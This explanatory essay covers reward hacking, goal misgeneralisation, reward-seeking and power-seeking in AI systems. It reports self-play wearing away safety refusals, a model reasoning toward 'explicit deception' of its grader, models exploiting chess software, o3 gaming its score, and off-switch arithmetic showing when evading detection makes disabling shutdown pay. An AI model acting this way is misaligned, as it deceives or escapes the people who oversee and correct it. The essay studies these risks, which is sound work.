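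The largest change was on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one. Its practice tasks had contained nothing explicitly harmful, but it had spent its training writing and analysing code, and no task had rewarded it for declining. A habit of always attempting the task would explain this result even if the model's goals had not changed.

### Would other training have done the same?

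One objection is that these models were not very safe to begin with. They were base models, trained to predict text but not to refuse harmful requests. Some of their responses may have counted as safe only because they were too confused to help anyone. If self-play made a model better at following instructions, it would also have made it better at following harmful ones.

This could account for much of the decline on the first three tests. The explanation fits RedCode-Gen less well, because that test's scoring separates refusals from useless code. Shao and colleagues also found declines in models that had received further training before they began to teach themselves. One, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Meta had trained to follow instructions, practised on planning tasks in generated environments. Another was SEAgent, a program that learns to operate a computer by practising tasks matched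 to its current ability. After this practice, the share of a set of risky computer tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, it had previously refused to help insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media, but after the training it opened an image editor and started work.

Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow, so further learning easily wears it away. This is plausible for Llama and SEAgent but a weaker explanation for the base models, which had received little safety training.

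The second objection is that ordinary training has the same effect. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and others, which found that further training could make a safe model less safe even when nobody intended it. If so, the cause may be any long stretch of training without safety examples, regardless of who wrote the tasks. Comparing each model with its earlier self cannot rule this out. A better experiment would train two copies of one model by the same method for the same number of steps, one on coding tasks it wrote itself and the other on coding tasks written by people. If both became less safe by the same amount, self-play would not be the cause.

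Even then, self-play would make the problem easier to miss. People who put together a training set can see that it contains no refusals and add some, but a system that generates its own tasks has no such step unless its designers build one in. The damage seems partly repairable. After extra safety training, the smaller general model's HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, which is only five responses out of 400 below the original 64%.

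One of Shao and colleagues' experiments avoids both objections because it did not change the model's weights. They took Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model that initially refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests, and let it work on ordinary software problems and keep notes on which strategies had succeeded. When given these notes, the model refused only 54.4% of the requests. Telling it to treat the notes as references and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. Since no further training could have eroded the model's safety, the notes must have caused the drop in refusals. It is less clear whether it mattered that the model had written them, since a human programmer's notes might have had a similar effect.

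In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent kept a record of its past decisions and the ratings they received. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and this one success was enough to make it offer refunds much more freely. This is a form of specification gaming, since the agent was pleasing customers at the company's expense.

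### Self-play as safety training

Researchers also use self-play to make models safer. In the simplest version, one copy of a model, the attacker, writes requests meant to provoke a harmful response, and another copy, the defender, answers them. A judge rewards the attacker if the response is harmful and the defender if it is not. As with Absolute Zero's proposer, the attacker has to keep finding new weaknesses as the defender fixes old ones. It can also try far more attacks than a human team could write.

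The defender needs a second reward for helping with harmless requests. Otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

Zhao and colleagues mention related methods that aim at good behaviour more broadly. One is eva, a 2024 method that uses self-play for alignment, which means training a model to behave as people want. Another is a prover–verifier game from the same year, in which one model writes solutions and another checks them. The game was meant to make the solutions easier to follow, which would also help people check a model's work.

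Training a system against an attacker can leave some weaknesses unfixed, as nine rounds of it did with the Go program KataGo. When the attacker and defender are copies of the same language model, they may also overlook the same weakness, so the attacker never tries the request that would have worked.

Judging is harder here than in Go, where exact rules decide who wins. Whether a response is harmful often depends on context. A list of dangerous drug combinations could help a nurse prevent an overdose or help someone cause one. If the judge is a model that gives too much weight to tone, the defender might learn to put a polite warning before the same harmful instructions, which would raise its score and make it look safer. People therefore need to test the defender with attacks not used in its training and read some of the responses themselves.

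## Whether the trained system pursues its reward

Even a perfect reward would not determine what the trained system pursues. Training makes behaviour that scored well more common, but it does not copy the objective into the network. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so training on that reward does not favour the intended goal. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for fetching the newspaper from the doormat may have learned to fetch newspapers, or to fetch whatever is on the doormat. Its owner can't tell which until something else, such as a parcel, is left there.

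In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training. The system then scores badly, even if the reward is right. This differs from specification gaming, in which a system like the CoastRunners boat scores highly because the reward is wrong.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it happens only if training is varied enough to teach the system real skills, rather than a memorised sequence of actions, and if there is a proxy that goes along with the reward in training but not afterwards. They expect systems to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or turns up more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced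 people who care more about food and love.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with many layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

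Experiments with other games gave similar results:

| Game | What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin, always at the right end | The coin was in a random place | Ran to the right end |
| Maze, first version | Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
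| Maze, second version | Reaching a yellow line | The maze held a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 tests) |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which outnumbered keys two to one | Keys outnumbered chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agent that chose the gem had not made an obvious mistake, since nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered. The behaviour with keys is more worrying, because keys were only useful for opening chests. While keys were scarce, an agent that collected every key it could find also opened plenty of chests. Once keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

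To tell a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for some goal, or it was following a fixed rule without any goal. In their test on a small grid, a program that went straight to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a program that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The distinction matters because a program that gets stuck can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use all its skills to achieve it.

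Later tests have mostly confirmed the CoinRun result. The coin is often in the agent's path, so an agent that ignores it will still pick it up fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The same paper describes another agent, ACE, which kept learning in the changed levels without any reward. It went back for the coin in a situation where the ordinary agent stayed stuck.

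More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The agent then coped with coins anywhere. The remedy is easy once somebody knows which feature to vary. The original levels already varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end.

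### What AlphaZero's search steers by

The CoinRun agents had a policy and a value function, as AlphaZero does, and the two learned different goals, neither of which was the coin. The value function learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while the policy learned to run right. Langosco and colleagues showed the value function 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its forecasts were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the value function rated the spot just before the wall most highly, but the policy continued through the wall all 114 times that the agent reached it.

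In CoinRun, the value function only helped to train the policy. AlphaZero's search uses its value function to choose moves, so a mistake in it affects play more directly. In the opening of a Go game, simulated paths rarely reach a final score, so the program picks moves that lead to positions the network rates highly. After training, AlphaZero can play without anybody computing a reward. If CoinRun's value function had guided a search like this, the agent would probably have run to the wall and stayed there.

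This matters little in Go, because losing games during training corrects wrong forecasts. The board and rules are the same in training and in matches, so no change like the moved coin exposes a wrong goal. Some errors survive training, as KataGo's did, but the only harm each can do is lose a game.

Learning from a mistake comes too late if nobody can undo the action. Suppose a program that manages a reservoir learned its value function from dry years, when more water was always better. In an unusually wet spring, it might keep the reservoir full until the dam overflowed. It would correct its forecast only after the flood had caused damage. Practising in a simulator would help if the designers had included wet springs.

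Searching can make such errors worse, because a program that picks the plan with the highest forecast tends to pick one whose forecast is too high. Suppose it compares 100 equally good plans, and its forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The forecast for the plan it picks will be about 0.25 too high on average. AlphaZero's averaging reduces this effect, but it can't remove an error that all the forecasts share, such as KataGo's error in rating its ring of stones as safe.

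The reservoir program chooses by its forecasts, so a wrong belief about floods leads to the same action as a wrong goal. One could argue that it has a wrong belief rather than a wrong goal, and the difference is real because better information would fix a wrong belief.

### Does reward become the aim?

So far the wrong goals have been things in the game, like walls and keys. A more capable system might instead learn to pursue the reward itself, and researchers disagree about whether to expect this.

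The argument for expecting a trained system to pursue its reward is that training searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. A system that understood its situation could earn a lot by working out what will be rewarded and doing it. This strategy works under almost any reward function. Where the scoring is faulty, it earns more than doing the task as intended, because the system can exploit the fault.

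Alex Turner (2022) argued against the view that a trained system pursues its reward in *Reward is not the optimization target*. On his account, reward changes a network by strengthening whatever the network was doing when the reward arrived. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts a clean plate in the rack. If it was attending to plates and racks, training strengthens its tendency to rack plates. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was having them and they helped it rack the plate.

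Turner argues that if reward were guaranteed to become a learner's aim, "your learning algorithm can force you to become a drug addict". The guarantees come from theorems about methods such as value iteration, which keeps a table of every possible state and passes value back from highly rewarded states to the states that lead to them. With enough repetition, even a distant reward affects the earliest choices. A person who never takes a drug, by contrast, never experiences its reward, so nothing strengthens the habit of taking it, even if they know how it would feel.

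In Stuart Russell's story of AlphaGo++, the program persuades its builders to fix its reward at +1. If Turner is right, a program could work out exactly how to get a permanent +1 and not try to get it, because it had learned to pursue winning at Go.

Both sides accept that reward strengthens whatever produced it. They disagree about whether thinking about the reward helps produce it. The answer depends on how often a system initially has such thoughts and how much they raise its score.

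Ajeya Cotra has argued that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably leads to an AI takeover. In *Appendices without specific countermeasures*, she described evidence that would count against this kind of worry. For example, a model would first show that it could recognise red, and would then earn reward for approaching red objects. Someone would correctly predict that it would approach purple objects instead, because purple was more natural for the learning method. Cotra would want to see many such results in different domains. CoinRun comes close but doesn't quite qualify, because running right earned the full reward throughout training.

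### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models are trained on text about AI training, so they are better placed than a CoinRun agent to reason about reward. The most direct test so far comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.

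Some behaviour of this kind is visible without any special method. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work on OpenAI's website, describes a case where a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Stating a different preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to tell them apart, because models can recognise that they are being tested. In one case, a model concluded that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

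Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They picked a harmless choice of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. A language model wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers. In these, OpenAI's grader preferred single quotes and OpenAI's leadership preferred double quotes.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
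4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used single quotes.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when leadership prefers them)

If the first copy used single quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. If leadership had more influence, the gap would be negative. The documents have to give the grader and leadership opposing preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it for their sake.

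To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Højmark and colleagues plausibly attribute this to weak training of that version, but the result still makes small gaps hard to interpret.

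They then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) of a reinforcement learning run for o3, taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The gaps between users, leadership and a made-up EU law changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

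A further experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its programming task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished.

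| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. The large change came when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it keep its promise. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a vivid example, the model recalled that leadership disapproved of deception, reasoned that the grader would fail an honest answer, and described its plan as "explicit deception" before carrying it out. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

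Training that rewards cheating also seems to increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one feature of coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

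### What this means for Turner's argument

A model with only a habit of finishing tasks would break its promise regardless of what the grader rewarded. The late o3 checkpoint did not behave that way, so reward can become something like an aim, at least in a language model after a lot of reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Turner's account of learning. Asking "what will the grader check?" may be a habit that reward strengthened because it led to higher scores. Højmark and colleagues cite a supporting finding by Anthropic. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

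The results do not show that reward is the model's ultimate goal. The model might seek a good grade for its own sake or to protect some other goal from further training, and the method counts both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current task. These motives could produce the same behaviour in training but carry different risks later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles an effort to score well.

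The evidence on growth over training also comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also retrains the model it measures, which could have side effects that nobody noticed.

### Does varied training help or hurt?

In CoinRun, varied training levels brought the learned goal closer to the intended one. Newer work suggests that variety can also move the learned goal further from the intended one.

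*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures behind these changes mathematically so that researchers can measure them. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

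A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose training includes 1,000 successful attempts. If all of them take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be strengthened 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick can be strengthened only ten times. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 100, so it could still be strengthened 1,000 times.

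*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking could win even when it was very rare at the start, if the training was diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability could be offset by multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works across many environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. This is a good reason not to treat every general strategy as suspicious. Doing what the user asked is also a general strategy, and it earns as much reward as aiming for a high grade wherever the grader is accurate. Aiming for a high grade earns more only where the two conflict, so the grader's accuracy matters as well as the variety of the tasks.

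This also explains how variety can both help and hurt. Moving the coin away from the end of the level helped because the reward still depended on reaching the coin. More levels of the same kind would not separate what the designers want from what the grader rewards, because the training score always comes from the grader. Designers would need situations in which they could catch and correct the grader's mistakes.

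### Systems that start from nothing

The o3 results probably do not apply directly to a system like AlphaZero. A language model already has concepts such as "grader" and "test" from human writing, whereas AlphaZero received only board positions as input and had no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model, partly because of "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which tendencies that are common at the start have more chances to be rewarded.

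CoinRun is a closer comparison, since its agents learned the game from the screen and their reward, without a language model's knowledge of graders. They ended up with crude goals like running right. Theory gives some reason to expect this. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training jumps from simple policies that do badly to complex policies that do well, and its experiment in a small grid world showed these jumps. A simple goal that already earned full reward, as running right did, would leave little pressure to learn anything more complicated.

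A self-taught system in a richer world could still learn to understand its reward. If David Silver's planned superlearner received rewards from people and learned to predict those people well, it would have some concept of what they reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that a low starting probability of reward-seeking would give limited protection if the training were varied enough. A system meant to learn everything would need very varied training. This is speculative, because nobody has measured reward-seeking in such a system.

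Measuring it would also be harder, because Højmark and colleagues' method needs a model that forms beliefs by reading documents. To test a system that had never learned to read, researchers would have to change its surroundings and watch what it did, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. They would first have to guess which things that always occurred together in training to separate.

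## When an innocent goal would set a system against people

A wrong goal does not necessarily hurt anyone. The CoinRun agents failed at their task but endangered no one. A system with a mistaken goal unrelated to people would become a threat only if it had a reason to act against them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently powerful robot with no goal except playing chess would copy itself onto other machines, steal, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). It wouldn't need to dislike people to resist them, because it can't play chess if somebody unplugs it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that the robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and that nothing in its goal counts against robbing a bank to get it. He concludes that it would behave "like a paranoid human sociopath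 fixated on chess".

Staying switched on and getting money are instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any final goal leads to the same few instrumental goals: staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal might lead to them. A system that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it valued.

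Bostrom adds qualifications that popular versions of the argument tend to leave out. Gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for a system that has no easy way to get them or that has equally powerful rivals.

### The arithmetic of an off switch

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to a system, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. The expected value is then 0.9. If an action that lowers the value by 0.01 would remove the risk of shutdown, taking that action raises the expected value to 0.99. A system that chooses the option with the higher expected value would take the action, even if it didn't fear being switched off or value its own existence.

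The result depends on the details, though:

| Situation | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a shutdown | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% chance of a shutdown | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 10% chance, but people catch 20% of attempts to disable the switch and shut the system down | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 10% chance, and people catch only 5% of attempts | 0.90 | 0.94 |

In the last two rows, the system has the same goal and differs only in how well it avoids getting caught. Its goal is best served by leaving the switch alone if people would catch more than 9% of attempts to disable it, and by disabling it if they would catch fewer. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore limited evidence that a stronger one would behave well. But if the goal counted disabling the switch as a loss of 0.5, disabling it would be a bad choice in every row.

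No legal move in Go makes an engineer less likely to turn off the computer. AlphaZero's training would not teach it to avoid interruptions either, because an unfinished game has no score to learn from.

Instrumental goals do appear inside games. AlphaZero gets no reward for capturing a queen, but it learns to value positions where it has an extra one because they usually lead to wins. When the hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game locked the ramps, they were denying resources to their opponents. This caused no alarm because the ramps were virtual.

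A chess-playing system with more actions available may behave differently. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told language models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the software around the game to register a win. They had roughly the same objective as AlphaZero but could affect more than the board, though what they did was far less serious than robbing a bank.

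### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Sceptics think that stories like the chess robot's project human psychology onto machines. In *Don't fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and status, and those who cared about winning left more descendants. Machines have no such history, so there is no reason to expect them to share this urge. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't determine what those goals are.

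There is good reason to think that a system can become more capable without seeking power. The most intelligent people are not usually the most eager to rule. Omohundro had said that his argument applied to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, however people built it, but AlphaZero became better at chess than any human while showing no sign of pursuing anything else.

Bostrom agrees with much of it. He warns against assuming that machines have human motives, and argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people file tax returns because not filing would cause trouble for their other plans, not because they have a drive to file them.

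Stuart Russell made the same reply to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no survival instinct. LeCun answered that competent designers would keep a way to add new terms to the objective whenever a machine misbehaved.

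The sceptics seem right that intelligence alone doesn't produce ambition. But even a system without ambition would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. LeCun's answer shifts the dispute to whether designers can notice and correct a bad objective in time.

### The power-seeking theorem

Alex Turner, who later argued that trained systems need not pursue reward, tried with several colleagues to settle the matter mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), they asked what the best behaviour would be across a range of possible reward functions, without assuming anything about a machine's psychology.

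In a small example, a system can either carry on and then choose outcome A, B or C, or let someone switch it off, which leads only to outcome D. We don't know its reward function, so we draw each outcome's reward independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is A, B or C three times in four. In those cases, the system gets more reward by carrying on.

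If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of A, B and C is worth 0.75 on average, whereas D is worth 0.5. Turner and colleagues define power along these lines, as the average value that a system could get from a state if it acted as well as possible:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward available from state s, and the average is over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the system can no longer affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

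The theorem doesn't require random rewards. If a reward function makes D the best outcome, say with 10 for D and 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C, swapping the rewards of D and A makes carrying on the best choice. Every reward function that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with a different one that favours carrying on, so at least half of all the ways to rearrange the rewards favour carrying on. In this example the share is three quarters, because 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards give the highest one to A, B or C.

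In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a bound of three-quarters for a toy environment they designed. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, which has far more possible outcomes, dying immediately would be the best choice under perhaps one reward function in a million.

The original theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the system always knows which one it is in.
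- The system behaves optimally for its reward function.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping rewards between them makes sense.
- In the result about shutdown, the system cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. If it cared only about the next step, having more options later would make no difference.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

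Turner and Tadepalli drop the first two. They show that similar tendencies appear in many systems that don't act optimally, as long as changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect them towards different outcomes.

Even when all the assumptions hold, seeking power isn't always the best choice. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a route that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions and a detour for the rest. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. They conjecture that optimal systems would gather resources at others' expense, but the theorem covers only keeping options open.

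### What the critics say

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed published criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent systems would pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

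Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The first claim therefore doesn't imply the second. The second doesn't imply the third either, since most people seek some money and influence but very few try to take over the world.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical post on a Utrecht University research blog, summarises Omohundro's view as "a goal always justifies the means". That fits the chess robot, whose only goal is chess, but it need not fit a system whose goals also take people into account, which is the kind Omohundro himself recommends building.

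One of Thorstad's objections to the theorem is a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The system can never leave this network and does nothing there but count sheep. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most reward functions should then favour Dreamland. In the small case above, replacing D with 1,000 sheep-counting states would make Dreamland the best choice for 1,000 out of every 1,003 randomly drawn rewards. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make systems safe. But if a sensible system would see that all the dream states are much the same, the reasoning is wrong, and counting states does not reliably predict what a system would do.

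The second answer seems right, because a system that makes paperclips would find no paperclips in any of the 1,000 states. But this undermines the theorem more than Omohundro's argument. He starts from one particular goal and asks what would help to achieve it, rather than counting goals. The paperclip maker would have the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being switched off.

Thorstad also objects that training doesn't assign rewards at random. If the values he places on helping an old lady across the road and on robbing her were swapped, he would have a criminal's motives, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming a criminal. Even if there are thousands of ways to harm her, he is no more likely to choose one. Similarly, the number of reward functions that favour power doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce a system that seeks it.

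This objection is stronger than Dreamland, but errors in training aren't random either. The key-collecting agent, for instance, learned to pursue keys, which had been useful as a means to reward. Training may favour this kind of mistake, because whatever helps with many tasks repeatedly occurs alongside the reward. Turner has since distanced himself from the original theorem for a different reason, saying that it treats reward as the thing a trained system pursues.

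Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would become catastrophic in capable systems. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the problem, but a model's answers are weak evidence about its actions. OpenAI's o3, for example, told METR that users would not want it to game its score, but it had done so anyway.

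His reassurance also depends on human data. Language models understand morality because they have read what people wrote about it. A system that learned everything from its own experience, which David Silver's company plans to build, would start without that understanding. Removing human examples could therefore make a system more dangerous even if its objective stayed the same.

Other philosophers question particular steps. Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, finds that a system with randomly chosen desires would tend to keep its options open, but points out that disempowering people might close some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support his conclusion. Southan, Ward and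 Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a system can be good at choosing means to its goals without preserving those goals. If they are right, goal preservation doesn't belong on Bostrom's list, but the off-switch example still holds, since it only compares outcomes under the system's current goal.

Maier and colleagues defend the pessimistic conclusion. They argue that no written objective fully captures what its designers want, and that no training process achieves its objective exactly, so some gap always remains. The gap matters if very large errors in the score are more common than very large real successes, because picking the highest-scoring systems then increasingly means picking the largest errors, and further training makes things worse. They think this is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and want to limit how far developers optimise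 it.

However, they say that nobody can measure in advance which kind of gap a system has. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the bad case is the usual one. They also assume that capable systems pursue instrumental goals, which Thorstad disputes.

### Rewarding power directly

If designers reward a system for having power, it doesn't have to discover that power is useful. Researchers have proposed a reward called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will observe a set number of steps later. Like the curiosity reward, empowerment doesn't require anyone to define a task, so it would suit a system that learns without human examples.

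Formally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next n actions and what it observes afterwards. Mutual information measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps.

Suppose that a robot on a grid can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. With n = 1, its empowerment would be:

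| Position | Squares it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner of a room | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Locked cupboard | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot with this reward would learn to stay out of corners and cupboards. If it could predict that a person was about to lock it in, it would also have a reason to avoid or obstruct that person. Because control over the future is itself the goal, this conflict doesn't depend on any claim about what most goals have in common.

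One reply is to reward the agent for increasing people's empowerment instead. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment in a game behaved like an enemy, while agents that maximised human empowerment were helpful. Such an assistant might open doors, fetch tools and keep out of the way without needing to know what the person was trying to do.

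Maximising people's options is an attractive goal, but having more options doesn't always make people better off. If someone asks for help locking away their cigarettes, an assistant with this goal has a reason to refuse. It would also have to decide whose options count, since giving one person more power can leave others with less. And if it expected people to have more options with its help than without it, it would still have a reason to stay switched on.

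### Four conditions for danger

The difference between AlphaZero and Omohundro's chess robot suggests what an innocent goal needs before it can set a system against people.

The system needs a model of the world that includes people, or at least the effects of what they do. This model can be simple. An agent could learn by trial and error that its reward stops when a certain door opens, without understanding who opens it.

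The system must also be able to affect people or the things they depend on. The models that cheated at chess could do this to a small extent, while AlphaZero could only make moves in a game.

The system's goal has to extend far enough into the future to make preventing a shutdown worthwhile. Suppose that completing a task is worth 1, that each day brings a 0.1% chance of a shutdown, and that preventing shutdowns reduces the payoff by 0.01. For a task that takes one day, the expected payoff is 0.999 if the system leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it prevents shutdowns, so it does better to leave the switch alone. If the task is rewarded only after 1,000 days, preventing shutdowns raises the expected payoff from about 0.37 to 0.99.

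Finally, the system must be capable enough to find a harmful plan and carry it out. The off-switch table shows how the same goal can give a weak system a reason to obey and a strong one a reason to resist.

| Condition | AlphaZero | Qwen models during Absolute Zero training | AI agents with internet access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of people | None | Yes, from human text | Yes, from human text |
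| Actions that reach people | Only moves on a board | Short programs that an executor runs | Websites, code and messages |
| Length of the task | One game | One puzzle | Often many steps |
| Ability | Superhuman at one game | Modest | High in some areas, such as programming |

A conscientious civil servant would also meet all four conditions. These conditions make serious harm possible, but whether it happens depends on how much weight the system's goal gives to people.

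Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argue in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* that learning from a fixed set of data, including unsupervised learning in the strict sense, is safe from this particular problem. A program that sorts photographs can't improve its score by changing which photographs exist, whereas a reinforcement learner earns reward by changing what happens next.

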